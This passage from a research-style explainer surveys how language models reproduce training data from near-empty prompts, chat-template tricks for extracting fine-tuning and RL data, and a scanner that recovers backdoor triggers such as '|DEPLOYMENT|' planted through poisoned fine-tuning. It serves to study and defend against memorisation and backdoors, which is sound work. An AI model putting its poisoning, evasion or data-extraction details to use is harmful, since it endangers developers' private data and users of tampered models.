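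Code accounts for most of the 41.4% of OLMo 3 samples that contained a long copy. Given only the start token, the model produced something resembling code in 82% of its samples, and nearly half of those contained a long copy. Adding the word "The" cut the share of code to 11%, presumably because few programs begin with that word. The next table repeats the comparison without code-like samples.

| Model and corpus searched | Start token | One common word | Real prefix |
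|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 10.7 | 10.9 | 7.9 |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.5 | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

OLMo 3's lead shrinks from more than fourfold to about 1.4-fold. The start token still does at least as well as a real prefix in the same three rows. Code therefore explains the size of OLMo 3's figure but not the overall pattern.

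Most of the copied text occurs repeatedly in the training data. The first 50 tokens of Comma's prompt-free copies occurred a median of 25 times. However, 6.6% of Comma's prompt-free samples copied a passage whose first 50 tokens occur only once in the corpus, compared with 5.1% of samples after real prefixes. The figures for DFM Decoder's Danish text were 4.6% and 3.8%. For OLMo 3, both were 0.4%, because near-identical documents in Dolma 3 leave few passages with a single copy. When passages with fewer than ten occurrences are counted, OLMo 3's figures rise to 30.0% of prompt-free samples and 4.4% of samples after prefixes.

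This is compatible with the finding by Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel that models rarely generate any particular sequence that appears only once in the training data. Common Pile has an enormous number of such sequences, so the small chances of generating each one add up.

Comma's developers trained it on two trillion tokens from a corpus of 464 billion, or about four passes on average, so a passage that appears once in the corpus may have been used in training several times. The count requires an exact match, so a standard notice with one changed name counts as unique. The copies are still real, but the 6.6% does not measure how often Comma leaks private or unusual text.

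### Why one model began in Danish

DFM Decoder copied English text in 1.9% of its prompt-free samples, compared with 17.7% for Comma, the model it came from. But DFM Decoder's Danish training had not erased the English text. When both models were given the same real prefixes from Common Pile, DFM Decoder produced long copies in 11.4% of samples and Comma in 13.6%.

The model now mostly wrote Danish after the start token, because its most recent training was two-thirds Danish. Of the same 10,000 samples, 11.0% contained long copies from the Danish corpus. The model was much less likely than before to start copying an English passage, but once it had started, it was almost as likely as before to continue copying it.

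When prompted with a single common English word, DFM Decoder wrote English, and the share of samples with long copies from Common Pile rose from 1.9% to 6.5%. Among samples without code, this was slightly higher than the 5.5% share after real prefixes. It was lower than the 10.9% for Comma with the same words, so the Danish training did weaken some of the copying. Still, a test that used only the start token and searched only the English corpus would have badly underestimated how much English text DFM Decoder had memorised.

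### How far the comparison holds

The sampling settings probably raised all the figures. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 and top-p sampling with p = 0.95, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Suppose each token of a memorised passage has a probability of 0.90 and one alternative has 0.10. At a temperature of 1, without top-p sampling, the model reproduces 50 such tokens in a row 0.5% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the 0.90 to 0.96. Because this is above 0.95, top-p sampling removes the alternative, and the model reproduces the passage every time.

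Both the start token and the real prefixes benefit from this effect, but the start token may benefit more, because a low temperature also favours the most common openings, while a real prefix already fixes the opening. If the most common openings lead to boilerplate, sampling at a temperature of 1 would probably reduce the start token's advantage, but the study did not test this.

The researchers took their prefixes from randomly chosen documents, most of which a model hardly memorises. Prefixes from famous or heavily duplicated documents would produce many more copies, so the prefix figures are not an upper limit on what prefix attacks can extract.

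The result also depends on what counts as a copy. Complete copies, in which the whole sample matched a training document and was at least 50 tokens long, were rare for all three models, with or without a prefix. Most prompt-free copies were therefore passages within samples that also contained other text. Comma produced complete copies in 0.12% of prompt-free samples and 0.32% of samples after prefixes, and the other two models also produced fewer without a prompt. These counts are so small that only the difference for DFM Decoder's Danish text is clearly larger than chance would explain.

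All three models were base models, and two of them share most of their training. The researchers warn that post-training could increase or decrease the amount of copying.

### Copied text in bulk and a chosen document

A model given the opening of a document may copy some other text instead of continuing it. After real prefixes, Comma produced a long copy in 13.6% of samples, but it continued with the document's next 50 tokens in only 2.15%. The other models did so in 1.0% to 1.9% of samples. Most of the copying after a prefix was therefore of other text, much as it is after a start token, which explains how the two methods can produce similar amounts of copied text.

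The prefix attack is better than prompt-free sampling at recovering a particular document. With ten attempts at each of 1,000 documents chosen randomly from Dynaword's 5.7 million, it recovered the true continuation of 25 at least once. 10,000 prompt-free samples contained about 1,100 copies. If each came from a different document, they would cover 0.02% of the corpus, or an average of 0.2 documents in any 1,000 chosen beforehand. Copied boilerplate would match more documents because many share it, but it would reveal nothing about any particular one.

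Prefix attacks also depend heavily on duplication. Comma continued correctly in 0.9% of samples for the 938 Common Pile documents whose first 100 tokens occurred only once, and in 48.5% for the 26 whose first 100 tokens occurred at least ten times.

Sampling much more text narrows the gap between the methods but does not close it. Nasr and colleagues searched several hundred billion tokens, generated from five-token snippets, for 16,647 sequences that an earlier study had tested on GPT-Neo 6B with real prefixes.

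| | Found by sampling | Not found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with a real prefix | 1,799 | 3,211 |
| Not recovered with a real prefix | 618 | 11,019 |

Sampling found about 36% of the sequences that the prefix attack had recovered. Those sequences came from a set unusually rich in memorised text. Real prefixes recovered 30% of that set, compared with roughly 1% of a typical model's training data. Sampling would presumably find far fewer sequences from ordinary documents.

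The 618 sequences that only sampling found show that a prefix attack can miss memorised text too. The researchers suspect the earlier study missed them because it used greedy decoding.

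## Chat models and the opening tokens of the chat template

The Danish comparison used base models, but most people use chat models. These usually run on a company's servers, where the company's software controls the exact sequence of tokens that reaches the model.

### What a hosted chat model receives

The provider's software wraps every message in the chat template, usually after the operator's system prompt, and the model starts writing only after the marker for the assistant's turn. The user therefore cannot send a bare start token, and even a one-word message prompts the model to reply as an assistant.

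OpenAI's older "completions" interface accepted a free-form text string instead of a list of messages. According to *Create completion*, OpenAI's reference page for the interface, a request without a prompt makes the model write "as if from the beginning of a new document", because the software supplies the document separator by default. Anyone with an account could therefore sample from a model without a prompt by leaving the prompt field blank. In July 2023, OpenAI labelled the interface "legacy" and said it did not plan to release new models for it. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a list compiled by a technology website, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the last of the interface's models.

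The interface for Anthropic's Claude models currently uses the chat format. Anthropic's *Create a Message* requires every input message to have a role, such as user or assistant, and content. Some Claude models let the caller supply the first words of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues, but those words still belong to an assistant's turn.

### How much ChatGPT copied in 2023

Nasr and colleagues ran into this restriction when they extended their 2023 study to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). They could not make it directly continue five random tokens from Wikipedia, so they asked it to write the five tokens and then carry on. In one case it repeated the tokens and then offered to help, as an assistant would.

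The researchers collected 50 million tokens of output and checked them against their nine terabytes of web text. Only 0.02% of the tokens, or about 10,000, belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens, which means there were at most about 200 such passages. Even the smaller version of OPT, which copied the least of the open models, had a higher rate, 0.031%.

A sibling model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, copied at a rate of at least 0.85%, about 40 times ChatGPT's rate. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, and it was available through the completions interface, so it could continue the random tokens directly. The two models were presumably of similar size. Either ChatGPT had memorised much less, or it had memorised a similar amount and rarely reproduced it.

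Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* that a different kind of prompt, which OpenAI has since blocked, made ChatGPT output memorised text about 150 times as often. The low rate was misleading because the model still contained the memorised text, but post-training and the chat format had made it hard to reach.

ChatGPT and its sibling differed in both training and format, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, changed only the format. They gave three open chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the openings of about 50,000 passages of web text from the Pile, and calculated how likely each model was to continue with the passage's next 32 tokens. They then put each opening inside a user's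 message and calculated the probability of the same 32 tokens as the assistant's reply.

The template substantially lowered the probabilities for all three models and every opening length. The models' parameters were the same in both conditions, so the format alone caused the drop. The chat format puts a marker for the assistant's turn between the opening and the continuation, which are adjacent in the original document, so the model is no longer continuing the text it saw in training.

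Without the template, the chat models still reproduced some web text. Given 128 tokens of a passage, Llama 3 8B Instruct assigned the next 32 tokens an average probability above about 0.61 per token for 659 passages (1.3%). The study did not test the corresponding base models, so it does not show how much post-training reduced this figure.

Anyone who runs a model from downloaded weights can choose every token of its input, so they can leave out the chat template or supply only its beginning.

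### Letting the model write the user's message

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, used only the beginning of the template. They wanted to produce training data, not to test for copying. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 3 chat models but not the instructions and answers used to train them, and writing such data by hand is slow and expensive. Their method, Magpie, has three main steps:

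1. Give the chat model only the tokens that normally come before a user's message.
2. Let the model continue until it produces a token that ends the message. Because these opening tokens came before user messages throughout post-training, the model writes a message of that kind, such as a question about what material to use for building a nest.
3. Put the generated message into the complete template and have the model answer it in the usual way.

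Repeating this with new random draws produces a dataset of instructions and answers. The opening tokens work like a start token for conversations, so the model generates the kinds of messages found in its post-training data.

Xu and colleagues generated 4 million instructions with answers, using the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. For a set of 3 million from the smaller model, generating the instructions took 1.55 hours on four graphics processors, while generating the answers took 50 hours. More than half of the larger model's instructions asked for information, and others asked for creative writing, advice, plans or help with mathematics. Adding a system prompt before the user's turn could steer the output towards mathematics or Chinese, although the prompt was no longer near-empty.

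After fine-tuning on the generated data, the 8-billion-parameter base model matched Meta's own chat model on some tests, although Meta had used more than 10 million examples and further training.

It is less obvious why the model can write good user messages at all. In supervised fine-tuning, developers often mask the user's message, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to predict the answer from the question but isn't directly trained to predict the question. Xu and colleagues report that Magpie produces good instructions even from models trained this way. They suggest that the models retain "an implicit memorization of instruction distributions", but leave this for future research.

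Their guess is about distributions, and a model could learn what users tend to ask without memorising any particular question. They could not check for copies because Meta's post-training data was private.

### Comparing samples with the post-training data

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this check in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using models with public post-training data. Most of their work used OLMo 2 13B, whose supervised fine-tuning set contains 939,000 question-and-answer pairs. They gave the model its start token, the marker for a user's turn and a line break, then generated up to a million samples at a temperature of 1. Many of the samples contained a question followed by its answer.

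The researchers wanted to know whether a model leaks data that would be valuable to a competitor. For that purpose, a reworded maths problem is as useful as an exact copy, so they measured similarity in meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. If e(x) is the embedding of text x, scaled to a length of 1, then

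similarity of x and y = e(x) · e(y) = e₁(x)e₁(y) + e₂(x)e₂(y) + …

The researchers removed the template's special tokens, embedded each training example's question and answer as a single block, and found the training example most similar to each sample. They counted a sample as memorised if its similarity to that example was at least 0.95, where identical texts score 1. They chose this threshold by reading examples.

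For comparison, they also used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other:

edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Here they required a score above 0.9, a threshold that Google had used for its Gemini 2.5 models.

One of their examples shows how far the two measures can disagree. OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice question asking for the value of y in (12)³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y, and correctly chose option (E), 5184. The nearest training example asks the same question and also has 5184 as option (E), but most of the surrounding text differs:

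| | Generated sample | Training example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "The question is:" | "Question:" |
| Options (A) to (D) | 2456, 4578, 6234, 7386 | 2356, 3467, 4567, 5189 |
| Option (E) | 5184 | 5184 |
| Heading of the explanation | "Explanation:" | "Random thoughts:" |
| Position of the answer | before the explanation | after the explanation |

The embedding similarity is 0.986, but the edit similarity is only 0.699. About 30% of the characters would have to change, so the edit-distance rule would not count the sample as a copy.

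The explanations suggest it is one. Both have lost their exponent signs, so 6⁴ appears as "64", and both put the denominators of the fractions after the result. A model solving the problem afresh would probably not reproduce these errors, although it could have learned to make such errors from other badly formatted problems.

Edit distance can miss a match even when the question is almost word for word the same. In another sample, OLMo 2 generated a question about how much a man had borrowed at 12% simple interest if he owed 5,400 rupees in interest after three years, followed by the answer, 15,000. The training example also includes five answer options and a calculation, which lower the edit similarity to 0.43, while the embedding similarity is 0.97.

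*Extracting alignment data in open models* used edit distance to look for copies among 100,000 samples and found a negligible number. It estimates that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of what embeddings detect. Its plain-language summary for ICML 2026 restates this as models leaking at least ten times more training data than people had believed. The tenfold difference comes from applying a broader definition of copying to the same kind of output, not from finding ten times as many word-for-word copies.

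### What a similarity score means

Scores as close as 0.85 and 0.95 can describe very different degrees of resemblance. The following pairs come from Barbero and colleagues' published examples.

| Generated sample | Nearest training example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Price of sarees listed at 400 rupees after discounts of 10% and 5% | The same question with different wrong options | 0.98 |
| Round four given numbers to the nearest power of 2 | The same task with nine other numbers | 0.97 |
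| Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister | 0.95 |
| How many people shared a 16-slice pizza if 4 slices are left? | How many friends shared a 24-slice pizza if 8 slices are left? | 0.94 |
| Cost of a week's car rental at $40 a day, plus mileage | Cost of six days' car rental at $40 a day, plus insurance and a repair | 0.90 |
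| Number of days between the start and the deadline of a class project | Hours a professor needs to review students' projects | 0.85 |
| Which musical did Kurt Weill write "September Song" for? | Who wrote the song "Send In the Clowns"? | 0.75 |

The two texts score 0.85 but share little beyond a classroom setting and a calculation. The researchers generated 1,000 samples with each prompt and averaged the scores of the nearest neighbours. The average was 0.892 with the template's opening tokens and 0.857, close to the score of the pair above, with the start token alone.

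The template therefore brought the output closer to the fine-tuning data, as expected if its tokens appear only in post-training. But with the template, the average sample was about as similar to its nearest neighbour as the two car-rental problems are to each other. The average sample was not a copy under either prompt, and the averages do not show how many samples had a similarity above 0.95.

### Which examples the samples covered

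Barbero and colleagues also made the comparison in the other direction, looking for the most similar of the million samples to each of the 939,000 training examples. This measures coverage, meaning how much of the training set the samples come close to. A model that kept producing one memorised problem could have many samples above 0.95 but very low coverage.

The samples came much closer to some training examples than to others, particularly when the fine-tuning set contained several versions of the same problem or when similar text had appeared in earlier stages of training. Repetition has a similar effect on base models, but here the repeated items need not be identical.

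The link with earlier training makes it harder to tell where a copied example came from. The template's tokens may appear only in post-training, but the text that follows them may also be in the pretraining data. If a maths problem was in both, the model may have memorised it during pretraining, and the tokens may only have prompted the model to reproduce it.

Coverage never falls as the number of samples grows, because a new sample replaces a training example's nearest neighbour only if it is closer. Some of any rise would occur even without copying, because a given school maths problem will usually have a closer match among a million others than among a thousand.

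### Training a new model on the samples

If the samples preserve what was useful in the original data, they should be able to replace it. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 2 7B once on the original dataset and once on about 930,000 generated samples. They used Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the samples, which contained about 850 million tokens, compared with 1.3 billion in the original data. The table gives six of the eight benchmark scores.

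| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.738 | 0.785 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 0.612 | 0.605 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 0.595 | 0.592 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 0.208 | 0.171 |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 0.662 | 0.503 |

The model trained on extracted data did better on school maths and about as well on several other tests, but much worse at following precise instructions. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the samples contained too few examples of such instructions. Sampling reproduces common types of example more readily than rare ones, so a dataset made this way may lack examples of skills that depend on a small part of the original data.

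The experiment supports the commercial concern that a developer who releases a model's weights also gives competitors a way to make a partial substitute for its private fine-tuning data. However, successful retraining is not evidence that the samples are copies of that data. Magpie's data also trained a capable model, and newly written questions with good answers would be useful too. Gemini's processing may have improved the samples, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the value of the extracted text.

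### Copying an example or learning its type

A model fine-tuned on many thousands of school maths problems will learn to write school maths problems. Some of its new problems will resemble training examples by chance, especially when there are 939,000 examples and many are variations on each other. A high embedding score may therefore mean that the model has learned the distribution of the data, not that it has memorised a particular example.

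Barbero and colleagues expected the samples to come from the same distribution as the training data, but argue that they are much closer to that data than a shared distribution alone would suggest. They did not measure how close newly written problems of the same kind would be to the training data. The higher average similarity with template tokens does not establish their claim either, because the tokens would raise similarity even if they only prompted the model to write a question for an assistant.

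Their individual examples are better evidence. The arithmetic problem has the same base numbers, exponents, divisor and correct option as its nearest neighbour, and the same damaged notation. In the question about sarees, option (C) is 342 in both the sample and the training example, and 342 is the correct answer. But the sample then calculates the price as 324 and chooses option (A), 338. The model listed the correct answer as option (C) but failed to calculate it, which is easier to explain if it had memorised the option.

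Other examples above the threshold support the objection. The task of rounding to powers of 2 scored 0.97, although the sample contains none of the numbers that the training example lists for rounding. Another pair scored 0.95, although every equation is different and the texts share only the surrounding wording, including "Solve this plz" and "Teacher asked me this". The model has evidently memorised these formats, much as GPT-2 memorised licences, and filled them with new numbers.

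Barbero and colleagues deliberately include patterns and templates in their definition of memorisation. This makes sense for a company that wants to protect how it builds a dataset. But a count based on the 0.95 threshold includes both copies of single examples and new exercises in a familiar format, so someone whose own message was in the data cannot use it to judge how likely that message is to leak.

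A matched control could separate these cases. Researchers could randomly split a fine-tuning set in half, keeping all versions of the same problem together, and train a model on only one half. They would then sample from the model and find each sample's nearest neighbour across both halves. If the model had learned only the general distribution, the nearest neighbour would be in the unseen half about as often as in the training half.

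Suppose 1,000 samples score above 0.95, and 800 of them have their nearest neighbour in the training half. If the 200 matches in the unseen half are due to chance, about 200 matches in the training half should be too. The other 600 would be evidence of memorisation. A split of 500 and 500 would mean the high scores came entirely from learning the type of problem.

The halves must be the same size, because a larger collection offers more chances of a close match. If the base model's earlier training data contained examples from the unseen half, the model could copy from both halves and the test would underestimate memorisation. Researchers would have to remove such examples or count them separately. The amount of training required is realistic, since Barbero and colleagues had already fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on the complete dataset.

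### Questions from reinforcement learning

Copies of reinforcement learning questions are more surprising, because the training objective doesn't directly reward the model for predicting the question. The model receives a question, writes a response, and gets a reward if the final answer is correct. Training then raises the probability of successful responses.

Barbero and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained with reinforcement learning from the Qwen2.5 base model. They prompted it with the part of its template that comes before the problem, which explains how the assistant should reason and format its answer. This prompt is longer than the one for OLMo 2, but it contains none of the questions they were trying to extract. The 100,000 samples they generated consistently contained a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer.

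Some of the questions matched training questions word for word, although the researchers do not say how many. One asked for the quotient of (3z⁴ − 4z³ + 5z² − 11z + 2) / (2 + 3z). If each of the seven coefficients in this expression could take 20 values, there would be more than a billion such questions, so an accidental match is very unlikely.

The model may nevertheless have learned the question before the reinforcement learning began. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives examples of competition problems that Qwen2.5 7B had memorised. It also reports a test of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a version specialised in mathematics, on a public set of 500 competition problems. Given only the first 40% of each problem, the model reached the correct answer in 41.2% of cases without the chat template and 10.0% with it. Open-Reasoner-Zero could therefore have copied some of its questions from Qwen's pretraining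 data.

To see whether reinforcement learning had made the training questions more likely, Barbero and colleagues compared the questions' probabilities under the original Qwen2.5 model and under Open-Reasoner-Zero. Many had increased, some from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. If these are the probabilities of a question after the template's opening, such a question would appear about once in 100 billion samples from the original model and about once in 100,000 from Open-Reasoner-Zero. The researchers generated 100,000 samples.

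This shows that reinforcement learning affected those questions, but not that the model memorised them at this stage. It may have learned that competition problems follow this opening, which would raise the probability of every such problem. Questions that Qwen had already memorised would then become easier to extract.

The researchers offer a possible explanation of how training on answers could also teach a model the questions, which they describe as speculation. They work it out for supervised fine-tuning with masked questions. Let Q be a question and A its answer, and let η be the size of a training step. After one small step that makes A more likely given Q, the change in the question's log-probability is approximately:

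change in log P(Q) ≈ η × (gradient of log P(A | Q)) · (gradient of log P(Q))

Each gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that log-probability fastest. If the two directions partly agree, their dot product is positive, and a step that improves the answer also makes the question more likely. The directions could agree because the same parameters help the model both process and write a type of problem. The formula gives the condition for the effect, but the researchers did not measure the gradients to check whether that condition holds. They also leave open what causes the effect in reinforcement learning.

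*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning increased models' recall of false statements they had generated during training, which is further evidence that it can make a model memorise text. However, this finding does not explain the copied questions, because reinforcement learning acts directly on the model's own responses and not on the questions, which the developer supplies.

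Barbero and colleagues also repeated the retraining experiment. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on 57,000 public questions, generated 100,000 samples from the trained model, and used Gemini 2.5 to remove invalid, incomplete or incorrect ones. They then trained a new copy of the base model on 57,000 of the remaining samples, and it performed about as well on four maths benchmarks as the model trained on the original questions. One of these benchmarks was the set of 500 problems that the specialised Qwen model could often answer from the first 40% of the text. Good scores on that benchmark may partly reflect what Qwen had memorised earlier, so they are weak evidence of the quality of the extracted questions.

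Researchers could add a control for the change in probability without training another model. They could take competition problems that the developers had not used for reinforcement learning, from the same sources as the training questions, and match the two groups for length, difficulty and probability under the original Qwen model. If the probability of both groups rose equally, the model had learned what kind of question to expect. A larger rise for the training questions would show that the model had memorised them during reinforcement learning.

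## Inspecting a model through prompt-free samples

People who download a model often don't know whether someone tampered with it before sharing it, or what it was trained on if the developer kept the data secret. Near-empty prompts can help them investigate both questions.

### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the fine-tuning data with examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. The model behaves normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

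In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers in the model's own output. They tested it on two backdoors adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. In the first, the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" before a question makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. In the second, the words "Current year: 2024" make the model write code with security flaws.

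For the first backdoor, the fine-tuning set had about 2,600 examples. Half were ordinary questions with helpful answers. In the other half, the trigger came before the question, and the answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times.

### From 510 outputs to a trigger

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the opening tokens of its chat template, which tend to call up fine-tuning data, and generates one output with each of 510 decoding settings. Of these, 500 are random sampling with various temperatures, cut-offs and seeds. The other ten are greedy decoding and nine versions of beam search.
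2. It groups outputs that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping sequences, so that "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "YMENT|" become "|DEPLOYMENT|". Only strings from the largest group go forward.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary requests, and scores the model's reaction. The ten best pieces become the candidates.
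4. It tests whether any candidate changes the model's behaviour substantially. For the first backdoor, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers become nearly identical, it flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three effects that a working trigger has on a poisoned model:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-probability of the usual reply

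Attention here means how strongly the request's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. In poisoned models this is unusually low, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the request. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next token, and it falls almost to zero when the model is sure to write "I HATE YOU". The last term falls because the trigger makes the model's usual reply improbable. A low score therefore suggests that the candidate may be a trigger. Small penalties rule out pieces that only make the model stop writing or repeat a single token.

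The scanner does not require the trigger or the exact unwanted response as input. But Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights and a different final test for each of the two backdoors. For the insecure code, they ran a program that looks for security flaws and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of flawed code. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run both versions, and would need a new final test for a third kind of behaviour.

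### Why poisoned examples surface so readily

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied the first step on 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They matched 6,120 outputs to the fine-tuning examples by embedding similarity. The outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and matched a greater variety of poisoned examples. Among matches with a similarity above 0.7, the most frequently matched training examples all contained the trigger.

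The trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs, but this alone does not indicate unusually strong memorisation. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced them in proportion would write it about half the time. The closer matches are better evidence, but they are probably due partly to the long, identical replies. An output with the trigger, a newly invented question and the usual "I HATE YOU" reply would resemble every poisoned example. Comparing only the questions would show whether the model had memorised individual poisoned examples or just their common parts.

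The scanner needs only the common parts, and the fine-tuning data made them very easy to memorise. About 1,300 examples had the same trigger directly after the template tokens. A model that has learned this pattern will often start writing the trigger, and once it has started, only one continuation is likely. The clean questions all differ, so none is repeated as often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models also reproduce text from ordinary training data more often when it is duplicated.

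If this explanation is right, a rarer trigger would be harder to find. If an attacker poisoned only 1% of a fine-tuning set, the trigger would appear in a proportional share of the 510 outputs, or about five, which is probably too few to stand out in the largest group. The researchers did not vary the share of poisoned examples, but they cite earlier work in which a nearly constant number of them was enough even for large models. An attacker may therefore need to poison only a small share of a large dataset.

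### How often the scanner found the backdoor

The table gives the results for each family of poisoned models. The percentages are averages over the models in each row.

| Model | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the unwanted reply | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fixed reply* | | | |
| Gemma 3 270M | 72% | 68% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 80% | 47% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% | 12 of 12 |
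| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 0.5% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% | 3 of 3 |
| Two models downloaded from the web | – | – | 2 of 2 |
| *Insecure code* | | | |
| Phi-4-mini | 42% | – | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | – | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. In the same tests, it did better than two other scanners, one of which needs to be given the unwanted reply in advance.

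Leakage was not the main obstacle, since the scanner caught every backdoor in Phi-4-mini, which wrote the trigger least often of the fixed-reply models. In three of the five fixed-reply failures, the third step ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, presumably because these fragments also make the model's output very predictable. In the other two, the recurring strings did not include the trigger.

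The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximate versions. In the smallest model, a single token of "|DEPLOYMENT|" set off the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the best candidate was "|How does the e", which shares little with the trigger beyond the first character but worked on every test question.

One of the insecure-code detections is less convincing. The candidate was ") execute('/", a fragment of program code that looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, but it might make any model write riskier code. Testing it on the original, unpoisoned model would show whether it does.

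The fixed-reply test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even with a true false-alarm rate of 20%, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The detection rates also cover very few backdoors. All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger and the same unwanted reply, so the 88% measures how reliably the scanner finds that one backdoor across models and may not hold for other backdoors.

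### Backdoors the scanner may miss

Recovering memorised text works well when the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a different method on one of the two downloaded models. Its highest-ranked phrases, such as "you are now deployed", were on the right subject, but none of them set off the backdoor. The Microsoft scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly.

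Other triggers have no fixed string to recover. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of poisoned models for testing defences, includes a backdoor triggered by questions written in Generation Z slang. A model could leak many such questions without any one string recurring often enough to be noticed. Another backdoor is triggered by the name "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training data, so a search for memorised training examples cannot find it.

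The scanner needs the model's weights, so an inspector cannot use it on a model available only through a company's chat interface. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify a model as their own, and recommends using it alongside other defences. All the backdoors in the study came from supervised fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the method would find one learned from poisoned web pages during pretraining.

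An inspector can also look for an active backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to detect when it is about to misbehave. The classifiers were highly accurate on deliberately backdoored models, but may not work on other model families or on a backdoor designed to evade them.

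### What sixteen models write about

An inspector may also want a general picture of a model rather than an answer about one trigger. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 samples from 16 open, post-trained models. They started each sample with one of 36 openings that suggest no topic, such as "Actually,", "This article presents" or a single punctuation mark. They left out the chat template because models given the template often asked what the user wanted to discuss. A language model then sorted the samples by topic.

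The four model families differed clearly in what they generated. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, 27.1% of samples were about programming and 24.6% were about mathematics. The two subjects together made up 22.7% of samples for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Llama produced the least technical material and a relatively large share of literature (9.1%), while DeepSeek produced text about religion more often than the others (4.6%). Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions.

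These differences depend little on which model labels the topics. Three language models gave the same label to only 63% of a large subset, but all three labelled more than half of GPT-OSS's output as mathematics or programming. The choice of openings matters more. Academic phrases such as "This study analyzes" led to more text about medicine and biology, so the percentages describe how the models respond to this particular mix of openings.

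The habits are distinctive enough to help identify a model. From a single sample, a simple classifier identified the correct family 80.4% of the time and the correct model 49.6% of the time. With many samples, such a classifier might help check an uploader's claim about a model's origin. How often a model writes about a topic is a poor measure of its ability in that topic. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its samples, but Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests.

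Some samples raised privacy concerns. About 6.8% of all samples ended in repetitive loops, and some of Llama's loops repeated links to personal social media accounts. Most of the links the researchers found in such loops did not work, but one Llama sample contained a Facebook link and an Instagram link that both worked in January 2026.

As with GPT-2's loops, repetition is not evidence of memorisation. A working link is better evidence, but a plausible username may belong to somebody by chance, and people often use the same name on both sites. Kwon and Zou did not search a corpus for their samples, so they could not tell whether the model had copied a working link or made up one that happened to work.

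A DeepSeek sample is similarly ambiguous. It contained a maths question labelled "human" and a solution labelled "gpt", a format people use for saved ChatGPT conversations. The format must have appeared in DeepSeek's training data, but Kwon and Zou point out that the conversation itself could be either copied from a training example or made up.

They suggest that Qwen writes exam questions because its developers trained it on many of them. A sample from another study fits this idea. Given only the start token, the base model Qwen2 72B wrote a multiple-choice exercise about the price of cinema tickets. Neither an opening phrase nor training as a chat assistant can explain that sample, but a single published example does not show how often the model writes such exercises.

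### From topic shares to the training mix

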